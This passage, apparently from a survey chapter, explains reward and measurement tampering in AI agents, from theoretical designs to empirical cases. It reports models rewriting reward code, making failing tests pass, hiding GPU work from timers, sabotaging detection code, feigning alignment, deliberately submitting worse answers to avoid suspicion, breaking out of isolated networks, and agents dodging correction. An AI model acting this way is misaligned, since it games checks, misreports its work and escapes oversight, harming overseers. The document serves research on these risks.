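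This approach is attractive because designers don't have to locate "diamond" in the model. They need only a trusted set of examples and a way to explain a network's output. But the detector might also raise an alarm about good but unusual causes. If the tutor invented a better way to teach, for example, scores would rise for a reason missing from the trusted data.

In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Michael Winer writes that, as of June 2026, anomaly detection is "mostly on the back burner" at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. He also treats the difference between making the world good and making the user think it is good as an unsolved technical problem. He suspects that ARC's tools, if they work at all, could train a model to do either, but expects that nobody will be able to test this for years.

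ARC now works mostly on an earlier step, predicting a network's behaviour from its weights without sampling that behaviour. It has an algorithm that estimates the average output of one simple kind of network more efficiently than sampling does. But the result holds on average over possible weights, and training produces very particular ones. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises the further difficulty that a search for explanations must account for rare scheming, which contributes nothing to a model's measured performance, without wasting effort on everything else that contributes nothing.

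Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he says he believes that explanations of a network's behaviour would help designers define what a system is trained on by the causes of its readings, and so come closer to rewarding facts about the world. ARC has spent little time on this recently because he expects finding the explanations to be the harder part. ARC's plan depends on these explanations being not much harder to find than the behaviour itself, which he rates at less than even odds. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

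### Are learned concepts already good enough?

Many people who work on AI think these problems will turn out to be mild. Christiano and colleagues describe the optimists' view that a predictor has to understand a situation to predict it, so translating that understanding into words may be the simplest way for it to answer questions. If so, honesty on easy questions would carry over to hard ones. Christiano and colleagues found this argument plausible but wanted a method that didn't depend on it.

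Language models have made part of the older worry look dated. Soares's system could no longer identify diamonds because programmers had tied its goal to one level of one model. A modern language model has learned about protons, carbon atoms and engagement rings together, and can relate them. Soares suspected that a solution would need models with several levels. Christiano and colleagues also thought the problem was unlikely to take the form of a clean break between two theories of physics. They worried more about networks whose calculations don't divide into concepts a person would recognise.

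Some experiments support the optimists. EleutherAI's *MAD research update* describes language models trained to answer accurately when a prompt began with "Alice:" and by a fallible rule when it began with "Bob:". The researchers report strong results in detecting which behaviour a model was using without labelled examples of both. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* found that detectors using a model's internal features worked well on some tasks, though not all. The model that learned to bluff on logic puzzles also supports them, since a simple classifier could still find the right answer in its internal activity. These experiments show that a network can represent a fact separately from its output. But in all of them people knew the correct answers and could check the method against them, so they don't test the cases that worried Christiano and colleagues most,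 where no person can tell what happened.

A concept that works for recognising things may also fail as a goal. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system that learns what a screwdriver is from 10,000 examples and then sets out to make some. It may produce extremely tiny ones, because they take few resources to make and its classifier still accepts them. Evidence from image classifiers is mixed. Small changes that a person would hardly notice can make an ordinary classifier label a cat a "dog". But when researchers altered pictures to fool classifiers trained to resist such changes, the cats did begin to look like dogs. Taylor and colleagues caution that other trick examples usually still fool even classifiers trained on many of them.

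How exact the concept has to be depends on what the system does with it. In Arbital's statement of the diamond problem, a program must turn as much of the physical universe as possible into diamond, so a slightly wrong concept of diamond could waste nearly everything. An AI tutor limited to five hours a week needs a much less exact concept of algebra, particularly if an examiner still interviews some of its students.

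## When does a learner gain by tampering with the measurement?

Even with a good test and a limit of five hours a week, an AI tutor may earn more by interfering with the test than by teaching. It could send the student the answers (measurement tampering) or log in to the school's server and change the script that subtracts the 40 (reward-function tampering). *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) works out when such interference helps an agent and how to design agents that gain nothing by it.

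Both kinds of tampering are defined by what the designer took for granted. The link between a target quantity and its reading always varies a little. For example, a student scores worse when she is tired, and a robot's camera shows something new when the robot turns its head. An agent tampers with the measurement when it pushes that link outside the range the designer allowed for. A self-driving car might exploit a bug in its GPS receiver to make itself appear to have arrived, then stop driving. An agent tampers with the reward function when it breaks a condition the designer relied on, usually that nobody rewrites the function's code or interferes with the feedback that trains it. Some versions of a Super Mario game have a bug that lets a player run any code by making certain moves, so a capable agent could set its own score.

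Drilling the student on the test's thirty types of equation is neither kind of tampering, because the score still correctly measures how many of the thirty she can solve and the script still subtracts 40 from it. A broader test would reduce the reward for drilling, but it wouldn't stop a tutor that can edit the script, because an edited script doesn't have to use the score.

### Paths from an action to a reward

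Everitt and colleagues analyse these situations with causal influence diagrams. Squares stand for the agent's actions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else that matters. A solid arrow means that one thing can affect another, and a dotted arrow into an action shows what the agent knows when it acts. In the tutor's diagram, at least three chains of solid arrows lead from an action to the reward:

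- action → what the student knows → score → reward
- action → answers sent during the test → score → reward
- action → reward script → reward

An agent has a reason to cause an event if it can do so and the event raises its reward. The agent can therefore gain by influencing something only if that thing lies on a chain of solid arrows from one of the agent's actions to one of its rewards. The designers want the tutor to use only the chain that runs through the student's knowledge.

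Sometimes they can remove a chain. For example, testing the student before the first lesson removes the arrow from the tutor to the baseline. Moving the script to a computer that the tutor can't reach would remove another, although Everitt and colleagues expect a sufficiently capable agent to find a way around most such defences.

The diagram can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists, because an arrow means only that an effect is possible. For example, the tutor would gain nothing by editing a script that already gave the highest possible reward whatever happened. The method also depends on the designer drawing every arrow. A designer who forgets that the tutor can email the student will miss the chain of arrows that runs through leaked answers.

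The diagram also doesn't show how much an agent would gain, which depends on whether the designer rewards a change or a level. Suppose the tutor leaks the answers to one test in the middle of a long course and raises that score by 30 points. Rewarding the level adds 30 to the tutor's total reward. Rewarding the change also adds 30, but subtracts 30 at the next test without leaked answers, so the tutor gains nothing without discounting and only 30 − 0.9 × 30 = 3 points with γ = 0.9. Rewarding changes therefore discourages brief tampering, but it gives no protection if the tutor leaks the answers to the last test, keeps leaking them or edits the script.

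### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues compare several designs in a small grid, where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around by walking into them. The designer wants diamonds in a goal area and no rocks. Two numbers set the reward at each step:

$$R = \theta_{\text{diamond}} \times (\text{diamonds in goal}) + \theta_{\text{rock}} \times (\text{rocks in goal})$$

The designer has mistakenly started the agent with +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. If the agent steps on the square where the user stands, the user corrects both numbers. The grid also has a square for each number, and stepping on it flips that number's sign. The designer assumes that the agent will neither walk around the user nor step on the number squares.

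A standard agent maximises the reward it will actually receive, which is calculated from whatever the numbers are at the time. With one rock and one diamond in the goal area, it earns 0 under either the mistaken or the corrected numbers. If it sets both numbers to +1, it earns 2, so its best plan is to change the numbers and push everything into the goal area.

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a remedy in 2007 for programs that can rewrite their own code. At each moment k, the agent judges every possible future by the reward function it has now, instead of the one it will have later:

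$$\text{standard: } \sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \theta_t) \qquad \text{current function: } \sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \theta_k)$$

Here S_t is the state of the grid at time t. Under today's numbers, a diamond in the goal area is worth −1. Flipping the diamond number tomorrow doesn't change that, so the agent can't raise the diamond's value this way. But the agent's later actions will follow whatever numbers are in force then, and its behavior depends on whether it plans for this.

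A change-considering agent plans for the correction. It predicts that, once corrected, it would push the diamond into the goal area and the rock out. Under its current reward function, that is worth −1 per step, while leaving the rock in the goal area is worth +1, so the agent avoids the user and gathers rocks. This is still tampering, even though the agent never rewrites its reward function, because the designer was relying on it not to dodge the correction.

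Everitt and colleagues show that such an agent has no reason to influence its reward function, except to preserve it, if three assumptions hold. First, the reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions. Otherwise the agent might change the function to convince others that the agent will cooperate. Second, the function must carry no information about how the world will develop, or the agent might alter it to learn something from the user's reaction. Third, the function must reward states of the world and not the contents of future reward functions.

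A change-ignoring agent plans as if it would follow today's numbers forever. It doesn't expect a correction to change what it does later, so it has no reason to avoid the user or step on the number squares. It heads for the rocks, passes the user on the way, receives the correction and gathers diamonds instead. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong developed the idea in 2016 for agents that people can safely interrupt. This approach doesn't need the assumption about information, because the agent plans as if it would never see its future reward functions.

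The drawback is that a change-ignoring agent doesn't protect its reward function from accidents or prepare for a correction that it could predict. It also won't look for the user, so if the user had been standing in a far corner, it would have kept gathering rocks. Some common learning algorithms may already resemble one design or the other. Analyses that Everitt and colleagues cite suggest that Q-learning tends to ignore changes to the reward function, while some variants of the related method SARSA take them into account.

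### Agents that try to learn the right reward

Another approach gives the agent a reason to seek corrections. A direct learner treats the right reward function as an unknown fact that no action can change, and the user's feedback as evidence about it. In the grid, it visits the user as soon as possible and then gathers diamonds. The feedback affects the reward only through the agent's own later choices, so the agent can gain only by making the feedback more informative. This again requires the three assumptions, applied to the feedback instead of the reward function.

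Designers usually want more informative feedback, but an agent could get it by forcefully interrogating the user. A direct learner also has to know how feedback relates to the true reward. It can't learn this from experience because it never observes the true reward, so the designer has to specify it. A tutor programmed to believe that teachers complain equally often about good and bad lessons would ignore every complaint.

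A counterfactual agent avoids that problem by maximizing the reward function the user would have given it if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy. In the grid, that policy is to walk to the user and stay there. Once the agent has learned how the user makes corrections, it can predict that this policy would have led to a reward for diamonds, so it gathers diamonds. Manipulating the real user doesn't change that prediction. But the agent may also ignore a correction that the user wouldn't have made under the harmless policy. For example, if a teacher objects to the tutor's late-night messages, the tutor might disregard her because it wouldn't have sent any under that policy.

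Both kinds of learner can take a lot of computation, but they can plan for several possible reward functions at once, which may make them more careful about side effects. Everitt and colleagues also suggest combining the approaches, so that the agent learns the reward in one of these ways but ignores possible changes to the learning process itself. The agent then has no reason to resist if the process goes wrong and the user replaces it.

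These results are deductions about agents that act optimally and learn while they act, and the assumptions may not fully hold in practice. The designer also still has to specify a good reward.

### The delusion box

Protecting the reward function doesn't help if an agent can control the function's inputs. In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described this as the delusion box problem. In Everitt and colleagues' version, a highly capable AI builds a box around itself and its reward function and controls everything that reaches them. The function still works as the designer wrote it, but its inputs no longer reflect the real world.

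Everitt and colleagues built a small version of this problem into their grid. The agent sees only four squares at a time, and its reward depends on how many diamonds it sees in the goal area. By visiting a special square, it can add a fake diamond that stays in its view wherever it goes, like a picture taped to a camera lens. The agent gets the most reward by filling its view with fake diamonds and walking to the goal area.

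An agent that shares a camera with its reward function has some reason not to tamper with the camera, because it needs accurate observations to act well. It loses that reason when the reward depends on a separate instrument. For example, an AI tutor that leaks test answers makes the test score inaccurate, but it can still see from its conversations how the student is doing.

In principle, a reward function based on the agent's whole history of actions and observations can solve the problem. In the grid, it would give a reward only if the agent took one step up, walked right and then stopped, which is the best way to gather the diamond. But a designer who could write such a function could program the agent directly.

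In 2012, Bill Hibbard proposed a more practical remedy: computing the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world. Many agents keep a summary of what they have seen and use it to predict what they will see next. An agent that tapes a fake diamond to its lens can still predict that the diamond will disappear when it clears the lens, and tracking the real diamonds helps it predict what it will see then. If the reward is based on those beliefs, the agent gains nothing from the fake. The same applies if the tutor leaks the answers and the student's score rises from 40 to 95, but the tutor believes that she would score 45 without help. A reward for the change in scores would be 55, while a reward for the change in the tutor's belief would be 5.

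The reward function must read the beliefs, which requires finding the right variable in the agent's model. That variable's encoding may also change. One version of a model might represent 90% confidence that the diamond is real as (0.9, 0.1), and a later version as (0.1, 0.9). The same reward function would then encourage the opposite behaviour. An agent that plans for such changes may try to stop its designers from updating its model, while an agent that ignores these changes has no reason to.

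An agent's beliefs also can't contain more than its observations reveal. Training a model to predict observations doesn't reward it for distinguishing real diamonds from fakes if no future observation could differ between them. Likewise, the tutor's belief about what the student can do alone is useful only if the student sometimes works alone and the tutor sees the result.

### Feedback on an action the agent didn't take

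Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, tried a different method on trained neural networks. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks a supervisor to judge the other. The supervisor considers an action's long-term consequences when judging it, so the agent maximises only its next approval.

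Suppose a tutor can either teach, which deserves a rating of 1, or hack the rating form, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever rating is submitted. At first it does each half the time. If it learns from ratings of the action it took, teaching gets 1 and hacking gets 10, so it learns to hack. With decoupled approval, the tutor asks for a rating of an action chosen independently of the one it takes. The hack still happens half the time, so it adds 5 on average to the rating of either action. Teaching then gets 6 on average and hacking gets 5, so the tutor learns to teach.

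In symbols, let δ(k) be the true approval of the queried action k, and c the amount that tampering adds. The average feedback is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{feedback} \mid k] = \delta(k) + \mathbb{E}[c]$$

The last term is the same for every k, so it doesn't affect which action looks best.

Uesato and colleagues tested tampering in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. Small apples are worth 1, and a large one behind a locked door is worth 10. The distance between two blocks stores the feedback, and the agent can push or carry the blocks. An episode counted as tampering if the feedback the agent received ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

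| What the agent learned from | Learning method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward stored in the blocks | Q-learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action taken | Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval | Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken | Policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | Policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward, stored out of reach | Q-learning | 6% | 14.8 |

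The agent in the last row had no reason to tamper, so its 6% presumably comes from knocking the blocks by accident. Most of the improvement came from switching to approval and removing the incentive to plan ahead. Agents that learned from approval of their own actions still moved the blocks when they came across them, but they didn't try to create opportunities to do so. Decoupling roughly halved the remaining tampering for the Q-learning agent and reduced it to the accidental level for the policy-gradient agent.

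Penalising tampering directly didn't work. Uesato and colleagues trained a detector that caught every episode of tampering by another agent, then used it to penalise an agent that learned from the stored reward. The penalised agent still tampered in 84% of episodes. It learned to nudge each block a little at a time, which the detector often missed.

Approval was unusually easy to get right in the experiment because the supervisor was a neural network that had learned from the true rewards. A human supervisor would have to predict the effects of actions that never happen. The mathematics also depends on the assumption that tampering raises the ratings of all actions equally. That assumption fails if an action raises only its own rating, as when a lesson persuades the teacher that lessons of that kind are excellent. Uesato and colleagues suspect that their method could still work if such actions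 are rare enough during training, but they haven't proved it.

Measured changes can't easily replace approval here, because a test measures only the effects of lessons the student actually had. A teacher or a model could predict how much a lesson she didn't have would have raised her score, but the reward would then be a prejudgement, subject to the ceiling on performance that Silver and Sutton describe.

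### The argument that advanced agents would seize their reward

The diagrams show which actions could raise an agent's reward, but not whether a trained system would look for them. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a sufficiently advanced agent would. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument with an imaginary box that always displays how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as its reward.

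Everything the agent has observed is consistent with its reward being either the number on the box or the number the camera records. The agent can test which is right by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera, and it finds that the reward matches the paper. An agent trying to maximise its long-term reward will then try to control what the camera records and stop anyone from interfering. Cohen argues that it would even build defences against comets to make its control slightly more secure, because its goal gives it no reason to save energy for people.

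The designers might try to rule out the wrong theory by holding up the paper themselves and pressing a button that means "this reward doesn't count". But the agent's data would then fit a slightly longer theory, that its reward is the number the camera sees whenever nobody is pressing the button.

The argument rests on six assumptions:

1. The agent forms theories about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
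2. It plans rationally and sees the value of resolving uncertainty.
3. It doesn't start with a strong bias towards the theory that its designers want.
4. Experiments are cheap.
5. The agent has enough possible actions that some plan would give it lasting control.
6. It can outwit people who try to stop it.

Cohen thinks a chess program would violate the third assumption, because the theory that winning brings reward is much simpler than one that includes a planet, a computer and a simulated game. But a tutor that works with computers and people already has to model them, so the theory that its reward comes from the school's server would add little complexity. An agent that optimizes only for its next hour would violate the fourth assumption, because an experiment would use up too much of that hour.

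In an article in The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter conclude that humanity would probably not survive if somebody deployed such an agent. The first four assumptions support only the claim that an agent would test where its reward comes from and prefer to control it. The prediction of catastrophe also depends on the last two, which are harder to assess because they concern how far a future agent's abilities would exceed people's.

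### The argument that trained agents won't want reward

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner rejects an earlier step in the argument, that an agent automatically comes to want reward. He argues that reward is a signal the training algorithm uses to strengthen whatever computations led to it. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. While the robot learns, it processes information about rubbish and bins, so training strengthens its tendency to deal with rubbish. If it later becomes clever enough to understand the button, it has no obvious reason to press it, because doing so would turn the robot into an agent that cares about buttons, and less rubbish would end up in the bin.

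Turner compares this with people who know that a drug would be rewarding and avoid it because they don't want to become addicts. Some theorems guarantee that a learner will eventually find the policy with the most reward, but they require it to explore far more than a real agent safely could. He also points out that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing people who aim mainly at it. Similarly, training that selects for reward also selects for anything that reliably comes with reward, such as a tidy room.

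He limits the argument to policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the world, though he thinks its main lessons apply more widely. He expects advanced agents to have some weaker desire for reward. He also agrees that AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises reward by definition, would take control of its reward, but he doubts that real training produces anything like it.

In the discussion under *Reward is not the optimization target*, Paul Christiano argued that a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world will tend to earn more reward by choosing actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. Training should therefore favour reward-seeking over time. Lukas Finnveden added that reward and task usually differ at least slightly. An agent that learns from human feedback can almost always do a little better by working out what its rater will like.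 The same applies to a tutor's test, because the results never match the student's knowledge exactly.

Steven Byrnes defended part of Turner's position. If early rewards come only with completed tasks, an agent might learn to want to complete the task, get the reward or both, and it is hard to predict which. Other features of training can also favour a policy that gets slightly less reward. Richard Ngo agreed that an agent might settle on other goals before training finds the policy with the most reward, but thought Turner had stated his case far too strongly.

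Cohen answers Turner directly in the Hear This Idea interview. He imagines an agent that plays a new video game every fifty rounds. To do well, the agent must treat the score as evidence about what it should be trying to do, and it could interfere with whatever shows it the score. He accepts that a chess program may simply "want to win", but says this is the same as being certain that reward comes from winning. He says designers need to know what would make an agent so certain. He considers evolution a weak comparison because it is slow and crude, and expects better training algorithms to discard less rewarding policies much faster.

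The disagreement depends partly on whether the agent keeps learning. The essay *two notions of a goal target states vs success metrics* distinguishes agents whose training ends before deployment from those that keep learning as they act. A tutor whose training has ended receives no further reward and acts on the habits and goals it already has. A tutor that learns from each new student's score gains is closer to Cohen's game player, because it must use those scores to learn what helps. It might still care only about algebra, but its designers would have less reason to assume so.

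An agent can also learn to tamper without wanting reward. If it stumbles on a way to tamper during training, the extra reward strengthens that behaviour, whatever the agent was trying to do. Turner accepts this and advises keeping the reward button away from an agent until it can foresee how pressing it would change the agent. His argument is about agents that haven't yet learned to tamper, and experiments on language models have begun to test what such systems do.

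Turner's robot might also interfere with the button because it cares about rubbish. In a footnote to the essay, Quintin Pope says an AI would probably want to control the button so that nobody could use it to change its values in a way it didn't endorse. The change-considering agent does the same when it avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. If Turner is right about what trained agents want, designers may have less reason to fear that an agent will seize its reward, but they still have to worry that it will resist correction.

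## Have trained systems tampered with their measurements?

Some trained systems have tampered with their measurements. The clearest cases come from AI systems that write programs for graphics processors and are rewarded for how fast those programs run. About a third of the programs one system wrote did some of their work where the timer didn't measure it. In other experiments, language models have rewritten their own reward or made failing programs pass their tests. Much of what people call reward hacking doesn't involve tampering, though. For example, a model that looks up an answer online exploits a weak check, but the check still works as its designer intended.

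### Experiments with planted loopholes

In 2024, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a language model that learns small exploits will go on to larger ones. They trained it on a series of tasks with increasingly serious loopholes, from flattering users to falsely ticking off items on a checklist. They then gave it a new task in which it could reach the code that calculated its reward. In 45 of 32,768 trials (about 0.14%), the model rewrote that code, which is called reward-function tampering, although nobody had trained it to do so. Neither retraining the model to behave well on the earlier tasks nor training it to be harmless eliminated the tampering.

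Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) object in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that this training was artificial. Developers don't normally teach a model to cheat step by step, so the experiment shows that a model can generalise from small exploits to tampering, but not that one would do so under natural conditions. Their review rates the evidence for reward hacking as "weakly plausible", a label for positive findings of limited quality. It covers studies found by August 2025, so it doesn't rate the more realistic experiments that followed.

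In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on contest programming problems without first teaching it to cheat. They rewarded it for passing an incomplete set of tests. The test program had three loopholes, but the model was given only the problems. Its pass rate on these tests rose to 86%. On a complete set of tests, the rate peaked at 49% after about 100 training steps and then fell to 12%. By the end, about 65% of its programs passed the incomplete tests but failed the complete ones.

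The model's reasoning about one sorting problem changed during training. At step 20 it sorted the list. At step 40 it submitted an object that the tests treated as equal to any answer, apparently believing that this solved the problem. At step 140 it submitted the same kind of object but wrote that this wasn't a solution and would pass the tests anyway. In this example, the model tampered with the measurement before it recognised that it was doing so. Over the whole run, however, its predictions of what the tests would accept improved before the exploits became common. The exploits subsided when the researchers switched to rewarding the model for passing the complete tests, but quickly returned when they restored the old reward.

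Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, distinguishes tampering with a measurement from breaking a rule. In one task, a model with 4 billion parameters had to repair software, and its reward depended on reports about the software's condition. During training, the model learned to interfere with the reports, so its reported score rose close to the maximum while the amount of real repair fell. In another task, the reward accurately measured finished work, and the model learned to get a higher reward by sending an outside service more requests than its instructions allowed. This broke a rule but wasn't tampering, because the model did finish more work.

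A model can learn such a violation even when only a minority of its training tasks reward it. When a quarter of them did, the model broke the limit profitably in 97.9% of test attempts after 128 updates. Shen tested only a small model and doesn't claim that larger ones would learn this more readily.

### Misconduct that spread from coding tasks

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic came closer to ordinary training in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They used real coding tasks from the company's training, choosing ones they knew could be exploited. They described some of the exploits to the model, either in its prompt or in documents added to its training. The model learned to tamper with its measurements by making the tests report success for programs that didn't work.

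The model also began to misbehave on tasks unrelated to passing tests, though nobody had rewarded it for doing so. It sometimes pretended to share its developers' aims, and when the researchers asked it to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Beigi and colleagues similarly found that versions of their model that reasoned better about exploits did worse on unrelated tests of conduct. This is only a correlation, but their model had received no hints about the exploits.

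When the training prompt said that exploiting the tests was acceptable, the model still exploited them, but most of the misconduct elsewhere disappeared. A likely explanation is that cheating against instructions teaches a model to be the kind of system that defies its developers, while cheating with permission doesn't. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this method, known as inoculation prompting, a partial remedy and cite later work in which it still led to unwanted behaviour. It also doesn't make the measurement any more reliable. An AI tutor with permission to leak the test answers might behave better elsewhere, but the student's score still wouldn't show what the student had learned.

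### Programs that distorted the clock

A program's running time seems like an ideal quantity to reward, since a clock supplies it and nobody's taste comes into it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L1*, trained a language model to speed up 250 graphics-processor programs. Its reward for each one was

$$r = \frac{t_{\text{old}}}{t_{\text{new}}}$$

where t is the running time. The logarithm of this ratio is the difference between two readings, so this is a measured-change reward on a logarithmic scale. A program that used to take 10 milliseconds and now takes 5 earns 2.

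A graphics processor can work through several queues of instructions at once, but the clock timed only the main one. In Li and colleagues' first attempt, 82 of the 250 new programs (32.8%) put work on other queues. If a 10-millisecond program moves 9 milliseconds of its work to another queue, the clock records 1 millisecond and the reward is 10, although the program runs no faster. The overall speed-up appeared to be 18-fold, which Li and colleagues call entirely artificial.

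After the researchers corrected the timing and closed other loopholes, the average speed-up was 3.12-fold and the median 1.42-fold. The model had therefore learned to write faster programs, but a few very large gains, including one of 120-fold, account for much of the average.

The programs didn't change the clock's code, but they made its reading differ from the real running time, so this was measurement tampering. Comparing the new time with the old one didn't prevent it from being rewarded, because no later, accurate reading cancelled the false gain. Repetition didn't help either. Li and colleagues time each program for half an hour, often over tens of thousands of runs, which averages out random errors but not an error that occurs in every run.

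Some programs evaded the timer in another way, by postponing the calculation until the correctness check, after the timer had stopped. GitHub users noticed this. Other programs were timed accurately but exploited weak checks. They shrank the task, or saved an answer and returned it for a different input. The saved answer occasionally passed because the checker allowed small errors.

In February 2025 the Japanese start-up Sakana AI announced a system called the AI CUDA Engineer and reported speed-ups of 10 to 100 times. The system asked existing language models for programs and kept the best ones as starting points for the next round, without training a model on running times. Import AI (2025) describes how a Twitter user examined some of the programs and found that the system had got around the correctness check. Sakana apologised and confirmed this in a statement reproduced in *Sakana AI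 Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. The system had exploited a flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory. The flaw Sakana described affected the check on the answers, not the timing, so the running times may have been correct for programs that gave wrong answers.

Sakana's revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), describes cheating programs with false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. According to *Kernel Contracts* (2026), the average speed-up on 200 tasks falls from 3.13 to 1.49 times when tasks with known loopholes are excluded. Both Sakana and Li and colleagues used tasks from KernelBench, a public benchmark. *KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, lists further exploits that its developers have seen, including programs that do no work but pass because the checker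 reads its answer from reused memory.

NVIDIA's researchers counted such exploits more systematically. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, had AI agents speed up programs over several rounds, and the agents in each new round could build on any valid earlier submission. They didn't train the agents on the results. Their filters rejected 589 submissions, 14.5% of the total:

| What the program did | Submissions | Type of exploit |
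|---|---|---|
| Calculated with less precision than the task required | 259 | Weak check |
| Replaced the functions that report the time | 134 | Altered measurement |
| Hid work on a queue that the clock didn't record | 100 | Altered measurement |
| Saved the right answer during the check and replayed it during timing | 67 | Weak check |
| Other | 29 | Mixed |

At least 234 of the rejected submissions (40%) therefore distorted the timing itself. One of the filters was a language model that read the code, so the counts may include false alarms and miss some exploits.

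*Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* reports similar problems in a benchmark for speeding up large, real-world programs, where up to 30% of a model's attempts were reward hacks that the correctness tests didn't catch. A patch can pass every test and still be useless to the program's users, so the tests were, at the least, a weak check.

### Exploits by released models

By mid-2025, released models were also tampering with their measurements. METR, an organisation that tests the abilities and risks of AI systems, describes in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) how models from several developers exploited bugs in its scoring code or subverted the set-up of the task. When METR asked the models about cheating, they disavowed it, so they seem to have understood that users wouldn't want it.

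Some of these exploits altered the measurement. R&D World reports that models replaced parts of the grading program, among other methods, and that the rate of reward hacking reached 100% on certain tasks where a model could see how METR would score it. Those were the worst tasks, so this rate isn't typical. In *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a programmer who tried to repeat the findings chose the most hackable task, which again involved running time. The AI had to speed up a training script without changing the model the script produced.

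Instructions don't reliably prevent reward hacking. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that, for one set of prompts, reward hacking occurred in 80% of runs with the original instructions and 95% when the instructions asked for methods the designer would have intended. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), Roth, Samanta and colleagues planted exploits in text-based games and tested 12 models. Forbidding exploits reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it, while threatening to replace a model if it lost had little effect. Most models cheated more as the games got harder. In a test of three models that remembered earlier games, a model that had cheated once almost always did so again.

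The models cheated in 17.2% of runs, averaged over four types of exploit, and individual models ranged from 8.5% to 28.5%. The most common type was exploiting a bug in the game's code, at 34.8%, and the least common was inserting text into an opponent's instructions, at 3.8%. None of the four types involved altering the instrument that measured success. The definition of cheating was also broad in one respect, because it included just opening a file that contained the solution.

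Weak checks can greatly inflate the scores of newer models. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain examined how Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 solved problems in SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real software bugs that people have since fixed. In 63% of its successes, the model had retrieved the existing fix instead of working one out. These fixes worked and correctly passed the tests, but the score no longer measured how well the model could repair software. When the evaluators restricted internet access and hid the code's history, the score fell sharply.

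Developers have reported some cases themselves. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos model, which gained unauthorised access to the right answers in one test, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The scoring program worked as intended, but the model had made its score meaningless and hidden the evidence. Shen describes an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face in which agents broke out of their isolated network and entered other organisations' systems to look for task solutions, not to attack the scoring.

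### Whether training makes models side with the grader

These cases show what models did, but not whether they did it to get reward. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether models act on their beliefs about the grader, the program that scores their output. They call this reward-seeking. It is hard to observe because a model that follows the grader behaves the same as one that follows its developers whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

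They therefore made two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents. One set of documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other set said the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. The researchers repeated this with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, both from a training run that included no safety training. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise:

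| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before reading any of the documents, the late version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate in the table, so the documents didn't introduce the dishonesty. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behaviour, which suggests that its honesty depended on what it expected to be rewarded for.

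Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless preferences, such as which style of quotation mark to use in code, because the late version might just have been more willing to believe documents. Later versions sided with the grader more when the documents gave it a different preference from users or developers. The results changed comparatively little over training when the conflict was between users and developers, with no grader involved.

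Training a model to exploit tests had a similar effect. In an open model with 120 billion parameters, it raised the average shift towards whatever the grader rewarded from 33 to 86 percentage points.

None of these models tampered with the grader during the experiment. The result supports Paul Christiano's expectation that training will favour reward-seeking over time, but it doesn't establish why a model follows the grader. The model might value reward for its own sake, or it might be trying to keep training from changing some other goal. The versions of o3 in the experiment lacked the safety training that a company would normally add before release.

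### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Working out what the grader rewards helps on every task, unlike a trick that works on one task and is useless on most others. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that reward-seeking becomes more likely as training tasks become more varied. In that model, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out very rare.

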